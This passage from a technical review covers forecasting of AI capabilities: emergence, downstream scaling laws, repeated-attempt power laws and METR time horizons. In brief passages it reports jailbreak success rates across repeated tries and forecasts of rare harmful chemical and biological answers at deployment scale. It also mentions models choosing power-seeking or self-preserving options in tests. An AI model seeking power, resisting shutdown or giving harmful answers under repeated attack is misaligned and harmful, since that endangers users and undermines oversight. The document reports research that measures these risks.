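If the floor E is above the threshold η, the ability never appears, however large the model. The choice of loss curve can therefore greatly change the scale at which an ability is expected to appear. In the first worked example, the predicted scales for an ability with a threshold of 1.6 would differ by a factor of twelve between the pure power law and the floored curve.

Plotting a continuous score against loss can distinguish steady improvement that accuracy misses from a true flat stretch followed by a rise. For the two exams, the evidence favours the flat stretch. Du and colleagues did not repeat the test on GSM8K, where answers take several steps and the ten-token argument should apply most strongly. The value of 2.2 depends on their training text and how they split it into tokens, so it doesn't carry over to other models.

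### The wrong options in a multiple-choice question

Loss on the right answer can improve while accuracy stays at chance. Suppose a small model gives each of four options a raw probability of 0.001, with the rest going to text that isn't one of the options. A larger model gives each option 0.01. The loss on the right option has fallen by ln(10), or about 2.3, but accuracy is still at chance because each model gives all four options the same probability.

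A second paper, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, measured how much forecasting information this comparison between options destroys. They tested five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and followed each question through the steps that lead to its score:

1. Take the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right option, out of everything it could write next.
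2. Convert it to a probability.
3. Divide by the total probability of the listed options, so that they add up to 1.
4. Give 1 point if the right option has the highest probability, and 0 otherwise.

For every question, they calculated the correlation between the value at each step and training compute across the models of a family. On ARC Challenge, a science exam, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 at step 1. Step 2 did not change the ranking of models. After step 3, only about 40% of the questions still had a correlation that high, and step 4 lowered that share further. Using the Brier score instead of step 4 avoided the further drop but did not recover the correlation lost at step 3.

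The probability a model gives the right option is often not enough to determine whether it answers a multiple-choice question correctly. A model that gives the right option 0.4 answers correctly if three wrong options have 0.2 each, but incorrectly if one of them has the whole 0.6. Forecasting accuracy therefore also requires forecasting the probability of every wrong option. Errors from ignoring the wrong options don't cancel over many questions, because the score on each question depends on which wrong options hold the probability.

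The 2024 result qualifies the 2023 paper's recommendation of continuous scores such as the Brier score, because a continuous score can be smooth and still hard to forecast. The result also makes Du's findings easier to reconcile with the smooth loss curves, since the right and wrong options can gain probability together for a long time before they separate. Following a question through the steps can show whether accuracy is flat because the model learns nothing relevant or because it learns what answers look like without yet learning which is right.

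A flat average can also hide opposite trends. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, grouped questions by difficulty. As models grew, scores on hard questions fell and later rose, while scores on easy questions rose, fell and then rose steadily. These trends initially offset each other, and overall accuracy began to rise sharply when scores on easy questions started their final rise. Grouping questions can thus show whether a flat curve reflects no change or two offsetting trends. Wu and Lo use the separate trends to predict where the rise in overall accuracy will begin.

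### Training the same model hundreds of times

Most scaling plots have one training run at each size. Runs that differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the training data, usually end at similar losses. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) found that for some abilities the seed can determine whether a model succeeds or fails.

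Researchers trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, which requires a method that works beyond the training lengths. At each size they trained 200 models that differed only in their random seed. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, one that handled the longer numbers well and one that did badly. As model size increased, a larger share of the runs landed in the successful cluster.

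This affects which curve a researcher sees. The most common result jumped sharply at one size, when the successful cluster became the larger one. The average over all seeds rose more gradually, and so did the share of runs above 20% accuracy, apart from a sudden change between two and three layers. In a similar counting task with 250 seeds, the team could pick one seed whose results rose almost linearly with size and another whose results stayed low and then jumped.

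Training one model at each size can hide a gradual rise in the probability of success. Suppose a failed run scores 0, a successful one scores 80%, and the chance of success at four increasing model sizes is 10%, 30%, 70% and 90%. The average score rises from 8% to 24%, 56% and 72%. A laboratory with one run at each size would see a single jump from 0 to 80% about 74% of the time, and the jump could fall between any two adjacent sizes. About 23% of the time, it would see a larger model score lower than a smaller one.

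Zhao and colleagues also recorded the highest loss on any token in each answer, a continuous score that corresponds to exact match. The results still formed two clusters, so harsh exact-match scoring does not explain them.

There was also a real threshold, at a smaller size than one would estimate from a single run. Models with one layer never learned to add longer numbers, even when the team made them wider. The cluster of successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer in the models whose width varied. Successful runs became the majority only at larger sizes. A task can therefore become learnable at a scale well below the one at which a typical model learns it.

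Nobody can train hundreds of large language models for such a test, so Zhao and colleagues started from existing Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random values, then continued training on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture.

| Share of MMLU questions in the mixture | Results of 80 runs of the 0.5-billion model |
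|---|---|
| 5% | Most near 0% |
| 10% | One cluster near 0%, another at 25% or above |
| More than 20% | All around 25% or above |

With 10% MMLU questions, the larger model scored around 25% or above in every run. At that share, the smaller model's loss on MMLU also formed two clusters, while its training loss varied smoothly around one value.

The clusters are weaker evidence about knowledge than they may appear, because they mainly separate runs that relearned the answer format from runs that didn't. Guessing on MMLU gives 25%, so a score near 0% means the model failed to give a valid option. Replacing the top layers also creates less variety than training from scratch, and that variety may differ in kind.

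The average can also jump. In an experiment on forming English questions, Zhao and colleagues varied the share of training sentences that pointed to the correct grammatical rule. Average accuracy jumped from near 0 to about 80% when that share reached 10%.

Training several models at each size can show whether every run improves gradually or whether individual runs switch from failure to success, with a probability that changes with size. One run at each size cannot show this, however good the scoring metric. But estimating a success probability near one half with a standard error of about 10 percentage points takes 25 runs, which is far too many for the largest models.

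### Fine-tuning as a forecast

All of these experiments need either some models in which the ability has begun to appear or a score that changes before the ability appears. When every existing model performs at chance, a curve that will stay flat and a curve that is about to rise fit the data equally well. Snell, Wallace and colleagues looked for a way to distinguish the two in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024).

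Fine-tuning means giving a trained model further training on examples of one task. Snell and colleagues found that it moves the rise to weaker models, and that more examples move it further. They describe the rise with a curve that is flat down to a threshold loss η and then slopes upwards:

score = B + S·max(η - loss, 0)

B is the score before the rise and S is its steepness. The threshold depends on D, the number of fine-tuning examples:

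η(D) = k·(ln D)^α + C

The constants k, α and C come from the data. The forecast takes four steps:

1. Collect checkpoints of a small model that score at or near chance on the task.
2. Fine-tune each checkpoint on different amounts of data, including amounts just large enough to produce a rise.
3. Fit both equations to all the results at once.
4. Set D to the handful of examples that would normally appear in the prompt, and read off the threshold for models without fine-tuning.

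They tested this on OpenLLaMA, a family of openly available models. They fitted their predictions to checkpoints with 3 billion parameters and checked them against models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four benchmarks, the predicted loss threshold was within 0.1 of the true one. They then removed the strongest checkpoints from the fit to see how early a forecast could succeed.

| Benchmark | Compute at the actual rise, relative to the largest run in the fit |
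|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

Loss changes slowly with model size, so an error of 0.1 in loss corresponds to a large difference in size. Elsewhere in the paper, Snell and colleagues forecast that LLaMA 2 models would begin to solve APPS, a set of hard programming problems, at a loss 0.15 below that of the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters. They estimated that a model would need about 325 billion parameters to reach that loss, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. At that rate, an error of 0.1 corresponds to roughly a two- to threefold difference in model size. They could not check the forecast because no LLaMA 2 model was that large.

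The method replaces one extrapolation with another, extending the curve for η from a few hundred examples down to the few in a prompt, so the form of that curve matters. A power law in ln(D) generally predicted better than a power law in D. Snell and colleagues compared the two forms on the same four benchmarks, so the reported accuracy is probably a little optimistic. One forecast for GSM8K failed, although an earlier one made from weaker checkpoints had succeeded.

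Even so, fine-tuning gives information that curve fitting alone cannot. Caballero and colleagues found that points well below a sharp break show no sign of it. Fine-tuning moves a version of the break into the range researchers can observe. This works only if the relationship between the fine-tuned rise and the ordinary one stays the same at larger scales. Snell and colleagues do not know why fine-tuning moves the rise, and they warn that the method may work less well for tasks that combine many skills, such as those AI agents perform.

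Their longest successful forecast covered about a fourfold increase in compute. For tasks on which scores have already begun to rise, they cite OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4, which covered a 1,000-fold increase. The contrast gives some idea of how much harder it is to predict where a rise will start than how it will continue.

### How often simple downstream laws hold

The disputed tasks could be rare exceptions. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked by going back to 46 benchmark tasks from an earlier study that had reported regular scaling. A downstream scaling law predicts the score on such a task, often from the model's loss. In the simplest successful cases,

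y = a·e^(c·x) + b

where y is the score and x measures the model's error on validation text. Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) followed a curve of this kind closely. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, varied too much to show a clear trend, showed no trend, or rose in an S-shape that is hard to extrapolate.

The 39% figure describes one set of models and tasks, and depends on how closely a curve has to fit. The remaining tasks don't necessarily have a real break, since noise, a narrow range of models or a harsh score could each put a task in the irregular group. Still, a researcher who assumes the simple curve for a new task without checking will often be wrong.

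Lourie and colleagues also found that the choice of validation text can reverse a comparison between models trained on different data. They compared models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, which has a different mix of sources. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, RedPajama models did better at a given loss when the loss was measured on C4 text, but C4 models did better when it was measured on a collection of computer code. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of a description, the two groups followed the same curve with C4 as the validation text and separate curves with code.

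Each comparison used the same models and test scores, and only the horizontal positions of the points changed, probably because training on C4 left models worse at predicting code than at the task. Repeating a plot with another validation text is an easy way to check whether a gap between two curves reflects the models' abilities or the text used to measure their loss.

Small differences in the test also matter. Ten of the tasks also appeared in a second study, which used some of the same training text but different model designs, prompts and answer formats. Lourie and colleagues highlight three tasks on which the trend changed. Scores on CommonsenseQA changed direction in the first study but followed a clean curve in the second, which offered a different number of answer choices. MMLU scores rose in both studies, but the curves differed considerably in shape and noise. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no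 questions, showed a trend in the first study but not in the second, whose models covered too narrow a range of loss to reveal it.

Repeating an experiment with a different setup can therefore show whether the shape of a curve comes from the ability or from a particular test. The BoolQ result shows that a flat line over a short range is weak evidence for any conclusion.

### Forecasting benchmark scores in 2026

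Recent work has made some benchmark forecasts more regular, mainly by changing what they predict. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) replaces near-chance accuracy on GSM8K and two other benchmarks with the loss on the correct answer, measured in bits per byte. For five easier benchmarks, it predicts the average accuracy instead of each score. Each measure followed a single curve when plotted against validation loss, across all model sizes and different ways of extending limited training data.

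This does not contradict Lourie's 39%, because averages and answer losses are easier to predict. If one benchmark out of five jumps by 40 points, the average moves by only 8. Even when the loss on GSM8K answers follows a regular curve, we can't tell from it when the model will start getting them right. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) uses an eight-task average and bits per byte for the same reason, but still finds much more variation in benchmark results than in validation loss. Where the curve has a clear minimum, its benchmark results and loss give the same best batch size (the amount of data processed in each training step).

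*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) presents BenchPress, a method that estimates a new model's missing benchmark scores from the few already measured. With a five-point margin allowed, the completed scores preserved 92.1% of the pairwise rankings between models. The method saves testing time, but it needs scores from a trained model, so a developer cannot use it to predict in advance whether a larger run will cross a threshold.

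*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reviews the main forecasting methods and notes that most need either a family of models trained at several sizes or benchmark scores already above chance for many models. Neither is available for a single run of a new design on a task that every existing model fails, which is where an unexpected ability would matter most.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes that carefully chosen scores reduce the irregularity but do not remove it. It also cites a 2025 result that models with the same loss have matching abilities across changes in size, architecture and even the way text is split into tokens, as long as the training data stays the same. This fits the evidence from Du, whose models shared one body of text and followed common curves, and from Lourie, whose reversals came from comparing models trained on different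 text. A forecast from loss to benchmark score is therefore more reliable within one series of models than between two developers' models or across a change in the training data.

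## What theories of scaling predict about the curve's shape

Theory could add to the evidence from measurement, because a mechanism that produces a curve may still operate outside the observed range. But a theory gives a reason to prefer one functional form only if researchers can check its assumptions separately from the curve and those assumptions still hold at the scale of the forecast. Theory and data are most closely connected for repeated attempts, where a model tries the same problem many times.

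### From exponentials to a power law

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent try. The probability that the problem is still unsolved after k tries is (1-p)^k, which falls exponentially. With p = 0.01, it is 37% after 100 tries and 0.004% after 1,000.

The problems in a benchmark have different values of p. If f(p) is the density of those values, the average share left unsolved is

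R(k) = ∫ (1-p)^k · f(p) dp

For large k, only problems with small p remain, and for those (1-p)^k is close to e^(-pk). Suppose that f(p) is close to C·p^(b-1) near zero, where C and b are positive constants. Substituting z = pk, as *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) does, gives

R(k) ≈ C·k^(-b) · ∫ e^(-z)·z^(b-1) dz

The integral no longer contains k, so R(k) falls as k^(-b). The average follows this power law even though the chance of failing any one problem falls exponentially with k. After k tries, the model has solved most problems with p well above 1/k and few of those well below it, so R(k) roughly tracks the share of problems with p below 1/k. A smaller b means more very hard problems and a slower decline in R(k).

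The result depends entirely on the hardest problems. Three benchmarks can share the density f(p) = 0.5·p^(-0.5), so b = 0.5, for all problems with p above 0.001 and differ only in the hardest 3.2% of problems. In the first, the same density continues down to zero. In the second, all of these hardest problems have p = 0.001, and in the third they all have p = 0.

| Tries | Density continues to zero | No p below 0.001 | Some p = 0 |
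|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27.0% unsolved | 27.0% | 27.0% |
| 100 | 8.8% | 8.6% | 8.9% |
| 1,000 | 2.8% | 1.6% | 3.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.89% | 0.00015% | 3.2% |

The first curve is a power law, the second turns exponential near k = 1,000, and the third has a floor. At k = 100 they differ by at most 0.3 percentage points. On a benchmark of 128 problems, the standard error from the choice of problems is about 2.5 points.

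The derivation rules out curves on which each further batch of tries solves a larger share of the remaining problems than the batch before. The easiest problems drop out first, so that share can only fall or stay the same. If it clearly rose, the tries would not be independent or p would be changing. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) adds that when the density of p vanishes fast enough near zero, the unsolved share falls faster than any power of k.

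A finite benchmark cannot follow a power law forever, because it has a hardest problem. With b = 0.5 and 128 problems, the hardest problem's p would typically be around 0.00006, and the curve would turn exponential after about 16,000 tries.

### Ten thousand tries per problem

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, let models try the same problems up to 10,000 times and measured coverage, the share of problems solved at least once. Even weak models improved a lot, with Pythia-160M's coverage rising from 0.27% to 57% on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. But coverage is useful only if someone can recognise the right answer. For Llama 3 8B on MATH, coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 tries to 98.44% at 10,000, while accuracy rose by at most one percentage point when a majority vote or a scoring model picked the final answer.

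Brown and colleagues fitted -ln(coverage) with a power law in k. When coverage is close to 1, -ln(coverage) almost equals the unsolved share, so their curve is nearly the power law derived above. The two figures for Llama 3 8B imply an exponent of about 0.5. The curve fitted most model-task combinations reasonably well but fitted some poorly, most visibly Llama 3 8B on MiniF2F-MATH, a set of computer-checked proofs.

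Their data also contain something like a floor. One GSM8K problem had a wrong answer in the answer key, which kept Llama 3 70B from reaching full coverage. No Pythia model solved any problem in CodeContests, a set of competitive programming tasks. Zero successes in 10,000 tries are consistent with a success probability of zero, but also with any probability up to about 0.0003. In principle, a model that samples its words at random gives every text some probability, so an exact zero usually has a cause outside the model, such as an error in the answer key.

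Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues later gave the derivation in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025). They noticed that independent tries should give an exponential, and confirmed this on individual problems using the Pythia results on MATH and a second dataset of repeated jailbreaks (attempts to make a model break its safety rules) on 159 harmful prompts. They also proved the converse, that under mild conditions a power law in k with exponent b requires a density near p^(b-1).

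One model, Llama 3 8B, was an exception. Attacks on it succeeded faster than any power law predicts. Its values of p explain why, since every prompt worked within the number of tries allowed, leaving no tail of nearly impossible prompts. This is good evidence for the mechanism, because the same measurements account for both the power laws and the exception.

The theory doesn't explain why the tail exists. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that benchmark designers deliberately spread out the difficulty of their problems, and that researchers pay more attention to datasets that produce neat power laws. If so, the exponent depends partly on the benchmark, and removing the hardest problems would change the curve's shape even if the model stayed the same.

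### Forecasting from fewer tries

If the tail of the distribution of success rates determines the curve, fitting that tail should give better forecasts than fitting the curve directly. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a distribution to the measured success rates and calculated the exponent from it. They put problems with no successes into a single bin, since those success rates were too small to measure. On artificial data with a known exponent, the method's relative error was about a tenth that of an ordinary straight-line fit on logarithmic axes, and it needed 100 to 10,000 times fewer tries for the same accuracy. On real data, they checked only that the two methods agreed when given all the tries. Because the artificial data followed a power law by construction, the test shows how well the method estimates an exponent, but not whether a power law is the right form.

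In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) forecast success at up to 1,000 tries from an average of 1 to 100 tries per problem, then compared the forecasts with results from 10,000 tries. The straight-line fit did badly and often predicted success rates above 100%. Part of the problem is that all the points on a coverage curve come from the same tries, so they are not independent, and a close fit to them is weaker evidence than it looks. The 2025 tail method did better but consistently underestimated success at large k.

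Their own method came closest. It gives more tries to the hardest problems and fits a beta distribution directly to the success counts. A beta distribution is a flexible density with two constants on the interval from 0 to 1. It always behaves like a power of p near zero, so this method also assumes that the curve ends as a power law.

*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) shows that data from n tries per problem do not fully determine R(k) for k > n. Expanding (1-p)^k gives powers of p up to p^k, so R(k) depends on the averages of p, p², and so on up to p^k. With n tries per problem, the success counts determine only the first n of these averages. Adding more problems makes those averages more precise but does not reveal the next one. Singh and Singh construct two benchmarks with identical distributions of success counts at 64 tries per problem, but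 at larger k, R(k) follows a power law in one and an exponential in the other.

They then treated the data from Brown and colleagues as if it included only 16 or 64 tries per problem, and calculated every share of problems that could remain unsolved at 1,000 tries, given the counts.

| Model and benchmark | Unsolved after 1,000 tries | Range allowed by 16 tries | Range allowed by 64 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
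| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 6.7% | 0.09% to 17% | 6.6% to 6.8% |
| Llama 3 70B, MATH | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| Llama 3 70B, GSM8K | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% |
| Llama 3 70B, CodeContests | 71% | 50% to 78% | 71% |

These ranges assume an unlimited supply of similar problems, so the ranges from real benchmarks would be wider. Even so, going from 16 to 64 tries shrinks the range for the smaller model on MATH from a factor of 183 to about 3%.

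The GSM8K case shows how assuming a smooth tail can mislead. One of the 127 problems has p = 0.0013, and all the others have p above 0.2. That one problem accounts for the entire 0.21% unsolved, and the curve beyond 1,000 tries is an exponential. A beta distribution fitted to the counts at 64 tries puts almost no probability near p = 0 and predicts 0.001% unsolved, about 200 times too little. On the other three, the beta fit came within about 45% of the measured value.

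### Rare behaviours at deployment scale

A developer who tests a model on 1,000 queries and then releases it to millions of users faces a similar problem, because a harmful answer that never appears in testing may appear after release. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a query's elicitation probability as the probability that the query produces a given behaviour. Users mostly send different queries instead of repeating one. If each query is an independent draw from the same population, the probability that none of n queries produces the behaviour is exactly (1-p̄)^n, where p̄ is the average elicitation probability across that population.

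So the functional form is known, but p̄ may depend mainly on queries so rare that the test set contains none of them. Jones and colleagues therefore forecast the largest elicitation probabilities. They convert each p to a score, -ln(-ln p), which rises with p, and turn to extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. For a wide range of distributions, the theory says, the highest values follow one of three patterns. They assume the Gumbel pattern, in which the logarithm of the share of queries above a score falls along a straight line as the score rises. If pₙ is the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds, this gives

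-ln pₙ = A·n^(-a)

They fit the line to only the ten highest scores in the test set, then read off pₙ for a larger n.

This is a power law without a floor, so pₙ approaches 1 as n grows. The alternative is a ceiling on how effective any query can be. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has p = 0.000001 and the riskiest in 1,000 has p = 0.00001. The power law through those two points gives 0.034% at 100,000 queries and 2.1% at a billion. A curve through the same points with a ceiling of 0.25% gives 0.016% and 0.13%. The forecasts differ by a factor of two at 100,000 queries and about 17 at a billion.

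For the main test, the team generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and calculated the probability that a model would give one specific harmful answer to each query. They fitted the method to 100, 500 or 1,000 queries and forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. They compared the method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

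| Quantity forecast | Typical error, Gumbel method | Typical error, log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 50-fold | 250-fold |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 6- to 7-fold | 2,000- to 11,000-fold |
| Probability of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 test queries | 20-fold | 300-fold |

The third forecast extended to 500,000 queries. 72% of the Gumbel forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. Since the typical error was 50-fold, the rest must have missed by factors in the thousands on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline, so it erred on the side of caution more often than the baseline did.

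A smaller test sampled 100 or 500 answers per query and counted any that contained the key information. The typical error was only about 1.5-fold, though the probabilities were much higher in this test. The method also did well at forecasting whether some instruction would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving options in multiple-choice questions.

These results support the Gumbel assumption over up to about three orders of magnitude. Deployed models handle billions of queries a day, and the test covers too small a range to show a ceiling that would matter at that scale. The test also assumes that users send the same kinds of queries as the test set, but attackers who adapt to the model will send different ones.

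### Theories of training scaling laws

For training, nobody can list the values of p. Theories instead make assumptions about the data or the network and derive how loss should fall.

Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, distinguish cases by which resource is scarce. In the variance-limited case, the model stays the same size while the dataset grows well beyond it. They assume that training approaches a smooth limit as the dataset size, D, goes to infinity. With finite data, random fluctuations around that limit raise the loss by an amount proportional to 1/D. If the data is fixed and the network gets wider instead, the gap from the infinite-width loss falls as 1/width. Both curves are power laws with a floor and an exponent of 1, and experiments on small networks matched that exponent closely. The floor comes from the resource held fixed, so when that resource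 is model size, a larger model would lower it. A floor fitted to runs that vary only one resource is therefore not necessarily irreducible loss.

In the resolution-limited case, either data or model size limits performance, and the other is effectively unlimited. Bahri and colleagues assume that the data lie on a smooth d-dimensional surface and that the network interpolates between its training examples. With D examples, the distance between neighbouring examples shrinks only as D^(-1/d). The error is a power of that distance, so it follows a power law in D with an exponent proportional to 1/d, typically about 4/d. The error falls with model size in the same way when model size is the limit.

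For networks trained on artificial data of known dimension d, the exponent was close to 4/d, but the relationship was less clear on ordinary image datasets. The power law would end if another resource became scarce, or if examples were so close together that the remaining differences between them were noise rather than a smooth pattern. In the linear models that *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) studies, the scarce resource has an exponent that depends on the data, while the plentiful ones have an exponent of 1. The paper points out that these two cases are not separate stages of a curve.

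Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, assume instead that models learn separate skills or facts, each either learned or not. They learn the most frequently used first, and the frequencies follow the same rule, i^(-(1+α)), as the features in the 2025 model of sparse autoencoders. Adding up the skills still missing after a model has learned n of them gives

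loss = E + c·n^(-α)

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the loss above the floor also falls as N^(-α). If each skill needs a fixed number of examples, it falls as D^(-α/(1+α)). As with repeated attempts, the smooth curve is an average of many curves with a different shape, and in this case each of them drops suddenly.

Michaud and colleagues confirmed this on an artificial task with 500 subtasks, where networks learned each subtask abruptly and average loss followed a power law. The evidence from language models is much weaker. The loss of six Pythia models fell with an exponent of 0.083, so skill frequencies should fall with a slope of -1.083. When they grouped 10,000 predictions of a small model into apparent skills, they measured a slope of -1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. That is compatible with any loss exponent α from about 0.04 to 0.44. Halving the loss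 above the floor would take a model 30 million times larger at the low end of that range and five times larger at the high end. Loss on most tokens also improved at several model sizes instead of dropping once. They attribute this to most predictions using many skills, but acknowledge that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation.

This model also shows how a curve can end without warning. Suppose the list of skills stops at the K-th. The sum then becomes

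loss = E + c·(n^(-α) - K^(-α))

Until the model has learned all K skills, its loss still follows an exact power law with a floor, but the fitted floor is E - c·K^(-α), which is lower than the true floor, E. With E = 1, c = 2.5, α = 0.1 and a million skills, a fit to noiseless data would give a floor of 0.37. The loss would follow the fitted curve until it reached 1, then stop falling.

*A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Maloney, Roberts and Sully, 2022) presents a theory in which the power law eventually ends. The theory generates data from a hidden set of M features whose variances follow a power law, passes the data through a random nonlinear layer, and fits a linear model to the result. The researchers solved this system exactly for large models and datasets. Loss falls as a power law in model size or dataset size while both are much smaller than M, but levels off early if the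 other is too small, much as in the equation that Kaplan's team fitted. Once either exceeds M, the power law breaks down and performance plateaus.

The team can set M in its simulations, but its value for language or images is unknown. No language model experiment had shown the new behaviour when the paper appeared. Under this theory, if a power law still holds at today's scales, we can conclude only that M is larger than those scales.

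### Several mechanisms with one shape

Theories based on a smooth surface, a list of separate skills or a hidden set of features all predict power laws, despite having little else in common. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) identifies at least three distinct explanations of the resolution-limited case alone. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) describes a single model that behaves like the skills theory under some settings and like the smooth-surface theory under others.

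*Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) shows in toy models that loss can follow a power law even when the data contain none. In these models, loss falls with an exponent of 1/3 whenever a single softmax layer, which turns a network's scores into probabilities, has to produce sharply peaked probabilities. The training signal weakens as the probabilities become more peaked, and this alone slows learning to a power law.

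If every theory predicts a power law, observing one does little to favor any of them. The theories give different predictions for when the power law stops, so the choice between them affects extrapolation. A straight line on logarithmic axes doesn't show whether the power law will end at a last skill, a limit on the number of hidden features or a level of noise.

Theories disagree about whether a scaling law's exponents depend on the data. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) proposes that changing the data or the architecture changes the coefficients but not the exponents. This conflicts with Bahri's experiments, in which adding noise to images clearly changed the exponent, although those experiments used image classifiers and the proposal concerns language models. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) take the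 opposite position for text, calculating the exponent for dataset size from two properties of the text: how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance between them, and how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the context gets longer.

The formula has no constants to adjust, yet its predictions closely matched the exponents of models trained on two quite different collections, TinyStories and WikiText. This match supports a mechanism better than a good fit does, because the prediction could easily have been wrong. The formula also gives researchers something to measure besides the loss curve. The forecast still relies on both properties continuing to change in the same way at longer distances and contexts than anyone has measured.

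## How AI success falls with task length

Averaging over unequal problems shapes repeated-attempt curves, and it also affects one of the best-known measurements of AI progress, which plots success against task length. METR, a research nonprofit, introduced this measurement in March 2025. Its main result is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which an AI succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this length measures a task's difficulty, not how long an AI can work unattended.

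### From timed tasks to a curve

METR's current suite has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest between 20 and 30 hours. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, times them, and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable timings for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead. Each AI usually attempts every task six to eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.

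METR then fits a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate:

horizon at p = h·(1/p - 1)^(1/β)

At 50% the bracket equals 1, which leaves h. At 80% it is 1/4, and at 99% it is 1/99.

The two constants determine the whole curve, so the 80% horizon is not a separate measurement. Thomas Kwa, a main author on the original work, pointed out in a January 2026 METR note that an AI that gets better at tasks it solves only 20% of the time can have a lower 80% horizon as a result, because the improvement makes the fitted curve shallower. Kwa would prefer a more flexible curve, but thought the suite had too few tasks to fit more than a couple of extra constants.

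### Constant and declining failure rates

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve with one constant. The curve follows from three assumptions: a long task is a chain of steps, the AI has to get every step right, and its chance of failing is the same for each minute the task would take a human. Success then decays exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon is the half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. If h is the 50% horizon, the horizon at success rate p is h·ln(p)/ln(0.5), so the 80% horizon is always 0.32 times the 50% one. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, METR's ratio was 0.25 (15 minutes against 59), a difference Ord considered within the margin of error. Judging by eye, Ord found that the exponential fitted some AIs better than METR's curve and others worse.

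Human success fell more slowly than a constant failure rate would predict. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded on about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%.

Gus Hamilton then fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for survival times:

p = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

With k = 1, this is Ord's exponential. With k below 1, the failure rate per minute declines as the task goes on. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted Hamilton's result and dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate. Ord was persuaded because k was significantly below 1 for every AI. The better fit alone was not enough, since an extra constant always improves the fit. Most values of k for the AIs were around 0.6, compared with 0.37 for humans.

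The table compares the three curves for an AI with a 50% horizon of 12 hours. The logistic row is close to METR's fit for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model that METR measured in February 2026.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on 10-minute tasks | Success on 120-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 232 minutes | 10 minutes | 99% | 0.1% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 109 minutes | 37 seconds | 95% | 6% |
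| Logistic, β = 0.6 | 71 minutes | 20 seconds | 93% | 20% |

All three curves pass through the same point at 12 hours, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of about 30. The curve with the longest 99% horizon also gives by far the lowest success rate on very long tasks.

The constants k and β are not interchangeable, so the order of the last two rows depends on the values chosen. A logistic curve as steep at 12 hours as the Weibull one would have β = 0.83 and a 99% horizon of about 3 minutes, more than four times the Weibull's. In Hamilton's fits, the logistic 99% horizon was twenty times the Weibull's, and the logistic fitted slightly better overall. Ord still leans towards the Weibull as the more plausible mechanism, but concludes that the data are not enough to tell which is right and that 99% horizons are very uncertain.

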